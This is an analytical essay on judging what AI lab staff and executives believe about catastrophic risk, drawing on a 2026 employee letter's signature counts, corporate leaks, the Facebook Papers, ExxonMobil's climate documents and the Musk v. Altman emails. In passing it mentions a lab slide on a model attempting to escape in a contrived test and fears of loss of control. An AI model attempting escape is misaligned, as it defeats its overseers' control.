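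Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the statement had 1,134 signatures by the first evening. The count on the statement's own page then reached 1,171, and by 2 August it was 1,324, according to Willison. So about 86% of those signatures came on the first day, and five days of worldwide publicity added fewer than 200. Perhaps the organisers had already reached most employees willing to sign, or perhaps most others weren't interested.

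akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list on the first day. It had 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from other companies. The organisers had checked the signatories' identities, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), but let them stay anonymous in public, and 267 did.

These totals are hard to interpret without the number of people who could have signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, includes a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided a slightly later count of signatures by the number of people who list each company as their employer on LinkedIn. The last column below instead uses headcounts of 5,300 for Anthropic, 4,500 for OpenAI and 5,600 for DeepMind.

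| Company | Signatures | Share of LinkedIn count | Share of headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | 7.8% |
| Google / DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| All three | 1,095 | 4.2% | 7.1% |

The share of OpenAI's staff who signed depends heavily on how the staff are counted. LinkedIn showed 10,473 people at OpenAI, more than twice the July headcount, perhaps because contractors and former employees list the company too. Anthropic's staff were three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign by LinkedIn's figures, but only 1.3 times as likely by headcount. Google's share in the last column is probably too high, because some of its signatories work outside DeepMind, for example in Google Cloud. On any of these figures, the great majority of employees hadn't signed, including nearly 90% of Anthropic's.

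### Who signed

Many of the signatories work outside the safety teams. Olson counted about 373 safety staff at four labs in March. Even if all of them had signed, about two-thirds of the 1,134 signatories would have had other jobs. The signatories include the head of Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool), several people who work on pretraining at OpenAI, account executives, recruiters and a labour economist. The letter is therefore better evidence about ordinary staff than the replies to Coxon, though safety researchers are surely still over-represented.

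Senior people are over-represented too. The signatories included Dario Amodei and at least four of his Anthropic co-founders, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. That fits Marks's claim about seniority, but senior people would also be over-represented if the organisers had tried hardest to get famous names, which thezvi thinks they did.

The signatories overlap with the other people who have spoken up. Hubinger, Marks, Thomas, Wolfe and Nanda all signed in July, as did Coxon and David Robinson, who both resigned within about ten weeks. A reader who sees a letter in July, a resignation in September and a set of worried videos a few weeks later may count some of the same people more than once. Few signatories resigned, and most are presumably still employed at the labs.

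Differences between companies may reflect how safe it felt to sign. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement officially, and Anthropic's staff could see their chief executive's name on it. Google hadn't endorsed it when Huxiu's article appeared. By a rough count of akrolsmir's list, about a third of Google's signatories stayed anonymous, compared with a quarter of Anthropic's and a fifth of OpenAI's.

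Meta complicates this explanation. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a piece on the same day arguing that doom talk and centralised regulation were the greater danger, yet only about a fifth of Meta's signatories signed anonymously. Those who signed may have been unusually brave, or less brave colleagues may not have signed at all.

Some people are also more inclined than others to sign letters. In February, a staff letter urged Google and OpenAI to refuse Pentagon demands over surveillance and autonomous weapons. More than 160 verified Google employees had signed it by the time Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) appeared, not far short of the 191 who signed in July.

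### What a signature shows

Supporting the statement doesn't require a high p(doom). An employee who puts catastrophe at 2% could still think the world should have tools to slow AI development, just as people who don't expect a fire buy extinguishers. Tom, at 1%, would happily sign it. Maya, at 15%, might sign because the tools could bind the rivals she distrusts, or refuse because she doubts they would.

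The letter's wording encouraged this breadth. thezvi, who supports the letter, praised it for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, was less pleased. He suspected that the phrase "emerging risks" would make readers think of models hacking companies, while many signatories had the end of humanity in mind. thezvi replied that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", and that the letter would have lost signatures otherwise. This ambiguity makes the letter poor evidence of what its signatories believe about the risks.

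Seventy of the first 1,134 signatories left public comments, which vary a lot. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow down "to survive". Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, said elsewhere that they had signed to guard against possible "tail-risks", but that they opposed stopping and expected "a thousand beautiful futures". Their colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and found that "they don't want a pause".

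Not signing shows even less about what an employee believes. Someone who didn't sign might not have seen the letter, or might distrust the US government, dislike petitions, or think this one is far too weak. If half of a company's staff were worried, and 15% of the worried and 5% of the others signed, one in ten employees would sign, roughly the share that signed at Anthropic. In that case, 75% of signers would be worried, but so would 47% of non-signers, barely below the 50% for the whole company.

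The same signature rate would fit a company where far fewer staff are worried. If only 10% of staff were worried, and 55% of them signed along with 5% of the others, one in ten would again sign. We can't tell these companies apart from the count unless we know roughly how often worried people sign.

### Thirteen signatures, then more than 700

Two earlier letters show how much the number of signatures depends on the personal risk of signing. In June 2024 thirteen people published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted AI companies to stop retaliating against staff who raise concerns about risk and to stop using agreements that forbid criticism. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* described all thirteen as former OpenAI employees, but OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety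 Oversight* refers to current and former staff. The letter's own list shows that four signatories still worked at OpenAI and signed anonymously. Nanda, at Google DeepMind, was the only person to sign by name while employed at a leading lab.

The four OpenAI employees who signed in 2024 were at most about 0.5% of its staff, whereas more than 7% signed "Pacing the Frontier" two years later. Staff had seen a lot of AI progress in between and probably became more worried. But signing was also less risky in 2026, because the signatories were agreeing with their employer, whereas the 2024 signatories had accused it of silencing people. We can't tell from the two counts how much of the increase came from changed beliefs rather than the lower risk.

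In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The Information had reported that the company had 770 employees, so over 90% of staff signed.

Over 90% of any company's staff are unlikely to agree wholeheartedly about anything. OpenAI's employees were about to be able to sell shares at a reported valuation of $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company had broken up. Even an employee who thought the board was right stood to lose a lot of money if it prevailed. Social pressure also grew with every signature, because the few who hadn't signed became more conspicuous and might soon be working for Altman after declining to support him. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a board member to remove Altman, also signed.

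The sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978 how such a movement can snowball. Suppose ten employees differ only in how many others must sign before they will. Ana signs regardless, Ben signs once one person has, Carla once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten sign. But if Ben needs to see two signatures first, nobody follows Ana, and the letter has one signature instead of ten. The ten people's opinions are almost the same in both cases, so a huge or tiny count can be very misleading about what a typical signatory thinks.

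A reader commenting on thezvi's post argued that the Altman letter worked because it pressured the company's own leaders, while "Pacing the Frontier" was an attempt to change government policy. In 2023 each extra signature made the threat of mass resignation more credible, so an employee might have signed mainly to make sure it succeeded. This weakens the earlier observation that most staff didn't see Altman's return as a disaster, since some may have signed despite doubts.

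Not signing was more informative in 2023 than in 2026. Everyone at OpenAI knew about the 2023 letter, and signing was the easy choice, so the few dozen who didn't sign probably had a reason.

### The suspicion of marketing

VandeHei and Allen report that critics of Anthropic and OpenAI think the companies hype the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. Staff who own stock would also profit from the hype.

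Thomas responded to this angrily. He wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo asked whether they would still do it once the shares were worth billions. The question is reasonable, since many federal employees overestimated their own readiness to report wrongdoing.

What people said before there was money in the field is better evidence. Benton vouched for Hubinger, his former manager, partly because Hubinger had taken up the subject nearly ten years earlier, before language models were a way to get rich. Hubinger's post is also hard to explain as marketing. A company about to sell shares might like people to hear that its technology is immensely powerful, but not that it has no plan for controlling it. Within about two days, politicians in Washington and London were talking about pauses,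 bans and treaties, which were unlikely to help sales.

This defence works less well for "Pacing the Frontier". Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff weren't defying their employer by signing a text it had helped to write and then endorsed. Some critics quoted by Huxiu suspected that leading labs wanted regulation to change the rules because they were losing their lead. That could be one of the companies' motives, and they could use their employees' fears to pursue it, even if every signatory was sincere.

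It therefore seems sensible to give more weight to statements that an employer would rather not have seen. Those from the four anonymous OpenAI employees in 2024 and the 62 signatories at Meta clearly meet this criterion. Hubinger's admission about the missing plan does too, but because Anthropic tolerates such posts, we hear from its worried staff more often than from equally worried people at a stricter company.

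AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fear is heartfelt but argues that Coxon belonged to an organised movement worried about AI before he joined a lab, and that the movement helped plan his announcement. If many outspoken employees were already afraid when they arrived, their fears are still real insider beliefs, but they would partly reflect who applies for such jobs rather than what people learn inside. There would then be less reason to expect the same views in colleagues who came for the salary.

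## Leaked documents and how they are chosen

A leaked document has usually passed through more filters than a resignation post, because someone has to pick it out of everything a company's staff produce. Reporters prize leaks because a memo to colleagues seems more likely to contain what its writer thinks than a resignation post or open letter written for the public.

### From an opinion to a headline

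People mostly write when they want to change something, so they rarely record routine agreement. Suppose twelve people at an AI company meet to decide whether to release a model. Ten think it is safe enough and go back to work. One thinks the tests missed something and writes a memo, and another writes a reply. The written record consists of an objection and a reply, though ten of the twelve had no objection.

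Beliefs that everyone shares may leave even less written evidence. Airline staff rarely email one another that planes can crash. If a whole team took it for granted that advanced AI might kill everyone, they would have little reason to write it down, and their messages would be about deadlines, bugs and computing budgets. A team that had never thought about extinction would write the same kinds of messages, so memos that never mention catastrophe could have come from either team.

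Some opinions are never written down because they are too sensitive. Lawyers tell executives to discuss certain things by phone, and many companies automatically delete chat messages after a while. These practices probably remove more alarming material than reassuring material, while most of the other filters do the opposite.

A document leaks only if someone willing to leak it can see it. One such person is enough, so a message to 5,000 staff is far more likely to leak than a note that ten people can open. Leaked executive writing will therefore mostly be messages sent to thousands of people by executives who knew that one of them might pass it on. Leaks will rarely reveal what a chief executive tells two co-founders.

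Next, reporters decide whether the document is news. An executive's memo is news if it contradicts her public position, but not if it repeats it. Suppose she sends 200 internal messages about AI in a year, and ten conflict with what she says in public. If leakers and reporters care only about those ten, every message the public sees will make her look insincere, even though the other 190 were consistent with her public statements.

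Finally, a reporter may quote two sentences from a 20-page document, and reporters usually cut the caveats first. Readers can check for missing caveats only if somebody publishes the rest of the document.

### What has leaked from AI companies

An insider who leaks deliberately chooses which document outsiders see. Some leak to win a dispute inside the company, perhaps to stop a deal or weaken a rival, so they have a reason to pick the most damaging page. Accidental exposures happen when someone misconfigures a website or sends a file to the wrong address. They should be the least biased towards alarm because nobody selects the documents, but they reveal only what somebody handled carelessly.

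The table lists six well-known cases.

| Document | How it got out | Subject | About catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No moat" memo, Google, 2023 | Someone shared it anonymously on Discord | Competition from open-source AI | No |
| Researchers' letter to the board, OpenAI, 2023 | Unnamed sources described it during the fight over Sam Altman | A discovery that might threaten humanity | Yes, but outsiders haven't read it |
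| Slack message, Anthropic, 2025 | WIRED obtained it | Investment from Gulf states | No |
| Tom Cunningham's parting message, OpenAI, 2025 | WIRED reported it | Research turning into advocacy | No |
| Memo on the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic, 2026 | Someone leaked it | The conduct of OpenAI's chief executive | No |
| Draft announcement of Claude Mythos, Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic left it exposed online by accident | A new model and its cybersecurity risks | Partly |

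Fortune (2023) identified Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, as the writer of the "no moat" memo, which he had published inside the company in early April 2023. Sernau argued that Google was losing its edge to open-source models and that OpenAI was no safer. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text a month later in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They cautioned that it was one employee's opinion and that neither they nor the other researchers they had asked agreed with it, but their headline still attributed it to Google. Similarly, many people later took Coxon's sentence about "the people building AI" for the view of a whole industry.

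Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told The Verge that he thought the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions. He added that Google's engineers often write such documents and that some leak and go viral. So the memo was one of an unknown number, and presumably more exciting than most. The Next Platform likewise pointed out that Google has thousands of researchers and tens of thousands of software engineers, all with opinions about AI.

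In a July 2025 Slack message, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he expected this to "enrich dictators" and was "not thrilled about it", but thought a company could hardly run on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. The article contrasts the message with his earlier argument that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, and that kind of conflict makes a message worth leaking. The message is some evidence of what Amodei will do to keep up with competitors, but he could have written it whether his p(doom) was 1% or 25%.

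Leaks can also mislead because people write things in anger that they no longer believe the next day. In a memo of March 2026, written during a dispute over the Pentagon's use of AI, Amodei described Altman's public statements as "straight up lies". After it leaked, he apologised for the tone. According to Fortune (2026), he said that he had written it within hours of a chaotic series of announcements and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He may have been more honest in the memo than in this explanation. But if a worried engineer types "we're all going to die" into Slack after a bad test result, a leak of that message would not tell us what the engineer thinks in an ordinary week.

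Anthropic exposed the draft by accident, so no leaker's motives affected the choice of document. But the company had written the draft for publication. Outsiders learned early what Anthropic planned to tell them about cyberattacks, but little about what its staff thought in private.

Only the OpenAI letter is directly about catastrophe. Days after the board fired Altman in November 2023, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to warn the board of a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources and had not seen the letter. Of the six documents, it is also the most likely to have been leaked because of an internal fight, though, as with most leaks, we don't know what the sources wanted.

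Six famous cases aren't a systematic count, so the fraction that concerns catastrophe doesn't mean much. Still, the public has learned far more from these leaks about money, competition and personal rivalries than about anyone's p(doom). One reason may be that staff seldom write about extinction, either because they don't think about it or because they all take it for granted. Another is that the subject is no longer secret: when a chief executive says on stage that the chance of disaster is 25%, a private memo with the same number would hardly be news. The lack of frightening leaks is therefore poor evidence that staff are calm.

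### What Frances Haugen photographed

The filters are easier to see in a much larger leak from another industry. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the Facebook team that dealt with misinformation, left the company in 2021 with tens of thousands of pages. According to Business Report's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook* (2021), she browsed Workplace, the company's internal social network, and photographed the screen with her phone because downloading files might have aroused suspicion. Her lawyers maintained that a large share of Facebook's staff could have opened most of the documents, whatever team they were on.

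Haugen chose the documents for a purpose. A friend said she felt her efforts to fix Facebook's problems were going nowhere and hoped public pressure would force a change. In CBS News' *Whistleblower*, an interview for *60 Minutes*, she recalled deciding to take enough "that no one can question that this is real". Gizmodo's *We're Making the Facebook Papers Public. Here's Why and How* (2021) describes the hope that investigators would have to conclude that things inside Facebook were far worse than executives had told investors. Even an enormous collection can be one side's evidence. An employee who wanted to show how hard Facebook worked on safety could presumably have photographed different pages from the same network.

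Some of the people who wrote leaked documents also left their companies. The documents CBS News reviewed included the August 2020 resignation letter of a researcher who complained that decision-makers had stifled promising ways to clean up the site. A letter like that is affected by both which people resign and which documents leak.

The Wall Street Journal had the documents first and began publishing articles about them in September 2021. A month later, seventeen American news organisations and a separate group in Europe were working from the same set, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). TheWrap's *The Facebook Papers* counted at least 97 articles by the American group within a few days, and noted that Haugen's press and legal team had invited the outlets to take part. All of the evidence came through Haugen, a single former employee, though someone following the news that week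 might have thought it came from many sources.

### The complaint of cherry-picking

CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, responded with a 1,300-word statement suggesting that the documents had been cherry-picked. The company's head of research made the case in detail in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021). The Journal had quoted a slide headed "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Raychoudhury objected that this was a third of the girls who had said they had body image issues, not of all girls. Of those girls, 22% thought Instagram made them feel better and 45.5% thought it made no difference. The slide covered twelve problems, and on the other eleven, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem thought Instagram helped than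 thought it hurt. Among girls who had felt sad, for example, 57% thought it made things better and 9% thought it made them worse.

The sample was also small. Facebook disclosed in *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, an annotated copy of the original slides, that fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries had answered the questions about body image.

Some news stories repeated another famous statistic without its denominator. The Journal reported that, among teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, 13% of British and 6% of American teenagers traced them to Instagram. NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021) found that these percentages came from 16 people in a survey of more than 2,500, and that other stories then applied them to teenagers in general. Those 16 people were less than 1% of everyone surveyed.

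Facebook's complaint was partly right, but the distortion began with a Facebook researcher, who wrote the slide's headline and left out that it concerned only girls with body image issues. The Journal restored the qualification, but in a clause that was easy to miss. Raychoudhury explained that the researchers highlighted the worst results because they wanted to fix them, and used shorthand because their readers knew the limits of the research. Safety researchers at AI labs presumably do the same. Their colleagues would know that a slide titled "Model attempts to escape" described one contrived test, but newspaper readers would not.

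Facebook was also selective. Its first reply to the Journal did not include the slides, and Input reported that it released them only after the Journal gave an hour's notice that it was about to publish. Its favourable figures came from asking teenagers for their opinions, as the unfavourable ones did, so any doubt about whether such answers can show that Instagram harms teenagers also applies to whether they can show that it helps. The psychologist Candice Odgers told NPR that most teenagers will say their phones harm them if asked, but that when she and her colleagues compared phone use with objective measures of well-being, they found little or no connection.

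Over the next two years, much more became public. Gizmodo's *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, posted documents that dozens of stories had drawn on. A Harvard laboratory then built FBarchive, a searchable collection of about 20,000 images and more than 800 documents, which has been open to anyone with a free account since October 2023. Shortly before FBarchive opened, New America's *Meta's Missteps* noted that the press had left out many details of how the company handled hate speech and misinformation, and that many of the documents were conversations among employees.

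A reader of the whole archive might also explain Facebook's problems differently. Haugen told *60 Minutes* that she wanted to show that Facebook put profits before public safety. Latanya Sweeney, who leads the archive project, emphasised in GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive* that nobody, at Facebook or elsewhere, knows how to moderate posts on that scale. Both may be true, but a story about executives ignoring warnings makes a better headline than one about a problem engineers don't know how to solve.

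The archive avoids the last two filters, news judgement and excerpting, but it still lacks anything Haugen didn't photograph. Its editors had good reasons to remove the names of ordinary employees, but without them it is probably hard to tell whether fifty worried comments came from fifty people or from five.

Future leakers may also have access to fewer documents. A former employee told the Washington Post, whose article Business Report reprinted, that Facebook had begun to restrict access to documents. Google had already done so after staff protested its handling of sexual misconduct by executives. At Apple, most employees can't see what other teams are doing, so few could assemble a collection like Haugen's.

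### ExxonMobil and the 187 documents

In 2015 Inside Climate News reported that Exxon's own scientists had studied and confirmed global warming decades earlier, and that the company had later spread doubt about it. The reporters interviewed former employees and read hundreds of pages of internal documents, many of them from 1977 to 1986. ExxonMobil replied that the reporters had "cherry-picked documents" to distort its history. It put many of the papers online and invited the public to read all of them and judge for themselves.

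Harvard researchers Supran and Oreskes (2017) assembled 187 documents for *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. These included the internal papers that had become public, the research publications that ExxonMobil had listed in its defence, and "advertorials", or paid opinion pieces, in The New York Times. They recorded whether each document acknowledged that climate change is real and human-caused, doubted it, did both, or took no position.

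| Kind of document | Number | Number taking a position | Share of those that acknowledge climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed only doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company had misled the public about its research but had not hidden it.

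The 80% figure for internal documents depends on a choice Supran and Oreskes made. Because scientists in the early 1980s had good reasons to be unsure, they excused doubts that the world was warming in documents written up to 1990, and doubts that humans were the cause up to 1995, the years in which the United Nations' climate panel reached each conclusion. Without this allowance, only 17% of the internal documents that took a position plainly acknowledged climate change, while 61% mixed acknowledgement with doubt and 22% expressed only doubt. Supran and Oreskes reported both sets of figures, but the 80% is in their abstract, and someone who reads only that will probably imagine much blunter memos than Exxon's staff wrote.

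A 1982 Exxon briefing stated that there was no unambiguous evidence that the earth was warming. It also gave a best estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth by 1.3 to 3.1 °C. Two journalists could each quote one of these statements accurately and give readers opposite ideas of what Exxon believed.

### The company's critique and the reply

ExxonMobil paid Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University, to review the study. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* summarises her objections. She argued that the people classifying the documents should not have known what the study was meant to test, but the investigators classified them themselves, and Oreskes had tweeted two years earlier that of course Exxon had misled the public. She also thought they had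 chosen the documents inconsistently and treated Exxon and Mobil, which merged only in 1999, as one company.

Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* reports that Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, complained to the journal that had published the study. He said the researchers had examined only a tiny percentage of Mobil's advertorials, and that the campaign group Greenpeace had picked them. Inside Climate News is a party to the dispute.

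In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that at most 4% of the companies' advertorials in the Times took any position on climate change, so most of the missing advertorials were irrelevant. They added that Swarup had not challenged their findings about the 187 documents and had not disclosed that his company paid Neuendorf.

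Payment is a reason to check Neuendorf's criticisms, but it doesn't make them wrong. Her point about the coders seems right to me. To test their method, Supran and Oreskes both classified a random 36 of the documents and agreed on the overall position of 89% of them. But two people with the same opinion of ExxonMobil could agree and both be biased. *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) later used algorithms to compare the wording of 180 documents, and found that the company had overemphasised some terms in public and avoided others. That method relies less on the researchers' judgement, but it measures emphasis and does not repeat the original classification.

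The complaint that the advertorials were cherry-picked was easier to test, because the advertisements were in a newspaper archive. In a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes searched the archive and examined 1,448 advertisements. For the years of the original study, 1989 to 2004, the number that took a position rose from 26 to 39, and the share expressing only doubt fell from 81% to 72%. So the Greenpeace collection had probably exaggerated the pattern a little, by up to nine percentage points, but the study's conclusion still held. Supran and Oreskes also revised a few of their earlier classifications, which may account for part of the change.

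The objection about the merger is stronger. The internal documents were mostly Exxon's, while the advertorials before 1999 were Mobil's, and comparing one company's memos with another's advertisements doesn't show that either company contradicted itself. Supran and Oreskes responded with new evidence, including a 1983 report in which Mobil staff discussed the danger that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would warm the planet, and examples of the merged company publishing doubts after 1999. That is a reasonable answer, but it relies on particular documents, not on the percentages in the table. The dates also don't match well, because only four of the 20 internal documents that took a position were from the years of the advertorials. The comparison is therefore largely between memos from around 1980 and advertisements from the 1990s. The peer-reviewed papers are better evidence on this point,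 because the company's scientists were still publishing them while the advertorials ran.

### What a defined set can and can't fix

When researchers specify exactly which documents they will count, a sentence gets no extra weight for being striking. ExxonMobil tried to rebut the 2017 study with a few sentences from two advertorials. Oreskes and Supran (2017), in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, could reply that both were already among the 187 documents in the study. Critics can also count the documents again, apply a different rule about reasonable doubt, or add missing documents, as the addendum did.

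But a careful count can't correct for how the documents were selected. Inside Climate News had published 28 of the 32 internal papers, and ExxonMobil offered 22 of the 32 in its defence, so the two groups overlapped heavily. When the company told people to read all of the documents, it was mostly pointing them to ones that journalists had already found. Writers in The New York Review of Books urged ExxonMobil to release everything that New York's attorney general had demanded, which would have been a much better test. Nobody outside the company knows how many internal papers on climate change its staff wrote in those years, so the 32 might be a tenth of them or a thousandth.

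Counting documents also gives more weight to the people who write the most. One scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, wrote or co-wrote 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed papers, so the 83% in the table largely reflects his views. Similarly, if a small safety team wrote most of an AI lab's papers on catastrophic risk, someone counting the lab's papers might conclude that its researchers were preoccupied with the subject, even if several thousand of their colleagues had never written about it.

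ExxonMobil could also decide which papers to keep and which to release. A court can force a company to hand over documents it would rather withhold, but not messages its staff have deleted or opinions they never wrote down.

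## Court records and what executives say in private

Only a few dozen people run the leading labs, and nearly all of them have said something publicly about catastrophic risk, so there is little selection effect to correct. But executives speak to investors, regulators, recruits and rivals as part of their job, and any of these audiences may give them a reason to say something they don't quite believe. Outsiders can check for this by reading what executives wrote when they expected no outsider to see it, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways such writing can become public.

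### Too much alarm or too little

Critics mostly suspect executives and their outspoken staff of exaggerating the risk to impress investors and to invite regulation that newcomers can't afford. Coxon suspected that executives understate their concern. In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but added, "I hear the same people express fear privately".

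Either habit makes public statements less informative. Suppose an outsider thinks an executive is equally likely to be worried or unworried. If worried executives warn the public 80% of the time and unworried ones 10% of the time, a warning raises the chance that the executive is worried from 50% to 89%. If unworried executives expect to profit from warnings and so give them 60% of the time, the same warning raises the chance only to 57%. Reassurance also becomes less informative when worried executives offer it. If 60% of worried executives and 80% of unworried ones tell the press that things are under control, an executive who says so still has a 43% chance of being worried.

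Both suspicions are also hard to refute, because people who hold them can dismiss any warning from an executive as exaggerated or any reassurance as toned down.

Coxon's claim is the more specific of the two, since he reports what he heard, but he names nobody and gives no examples in his post. We also can't tell from it how likely these executives think a catastrophe is, because a person can express fear about a 3% chance. Even in private, an executive at a company founded to make AI safe might sound more worried than they are when talking to a frightened young researcher, just as they might sound calmer than they are with a reporter.

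### What the leaders have said in public

In 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, lists at least nine other leaders of these companies and xAI who signed it. The statement gives no probability, but Amodei later put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%.

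Altman's tone has varied the most. He said in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and in 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us". In a 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected living through the arrival of superintelligence to feel "impressive but manageable". He grew calmer as OpenAI grew, which fits poorly with the theory that he uses fear to raise money and better with the theory of softened language. In 2023 he urged senators to require federal licences for AI, but in 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He may also simply have changed his mind.

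Meta would presumably have talked about extinction if that were a good way to sell AI, but its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, called such concerns "complete B.S." Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out, although Hassabis, who works for him, thinks the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. These examples don't rule out the suspicion that talk of extinction is marketing, because Meta and Google have huge existing businesses that regulation could hurt, whereas a start-up that needs billions of dollars might gain more from alarm.

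By September 2026 several leaders sounded very worried. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act". On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for a slower pace, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. The essay opened with two of Coxon's concerns, self-improving AI and the attack on Hugging Face. Several of Amodei's co-founders had signed the July letter. All of this fits Samuel Marks's remark that senior staff worry more than junior ones.

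Amodei also responded directly to Coxon, who had just accused his company of gambling with people's lives. paddo quotes Amodei telling CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." This doesn't show whether he accepts Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened in private. The two differ on policy. Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

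paddo concludes that the two men never disagreed about the danger, only about who should be in charge. That goes further than the quotation does, since two people can agree on most things and still have very different p(doom)s. Anthropic's official statement to CBS, meanwhile, praised its safeguards as some of the strongest in the industry. Someone who read only that statement would have had no idea that its chief executive mostly agreed with Coxon.

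Alex Bores, a New York legislator, prefers to judge the companies by their lobbying. He wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would have required outside audits. Lobbying costs money, so it probably shows a company's priorities better than an essay does. But it is a poor measure of p(doom), because an executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% may still fight a law that seems useless or that would slow only their own company.

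### The lawsuit that opened the founders' emails

Musk, Altman and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. Musk gave about $38 million, left the board in 2018 and later started xAI, which competes with OpenAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the non-profit mission. OpenAI argued that he was trying to hamper a competitor.

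The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They applied a three-year time limit and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026).

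The documents from the case are better evidence of insiders' beliefs than the verdict is. Both sides had to hand over emails, text messages and Brockman's private journal. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the emails in full, and Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, written for The Verge, goes through the trial exhibits one by one. The table gives the main private remarks about the dangers of AI. Ilya Sutskever was then OpenAI's research director, and Shivon Zilis was Musk's go-between with the company.

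| Date | From and to | Remark about the danger | Purpose of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman to Musk | It is "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI | Proposing a new lab |
| November 2015 | Altman to Musk | The board should have to approve the release of anything that might endanger humanity | Planning the lab's rules |
| November 2015 | Musk to Altman | AI is "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat" | Explaining how much time he would give |
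| January 2016 | Hassabis to Musk | Making AI open-source may increase the risk to the world | Criticising a rival's strategy |
| January 2016 | Sutskever to Musk, Altman and Brockman | Openness could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI | Responding to Hassabis's criticism |
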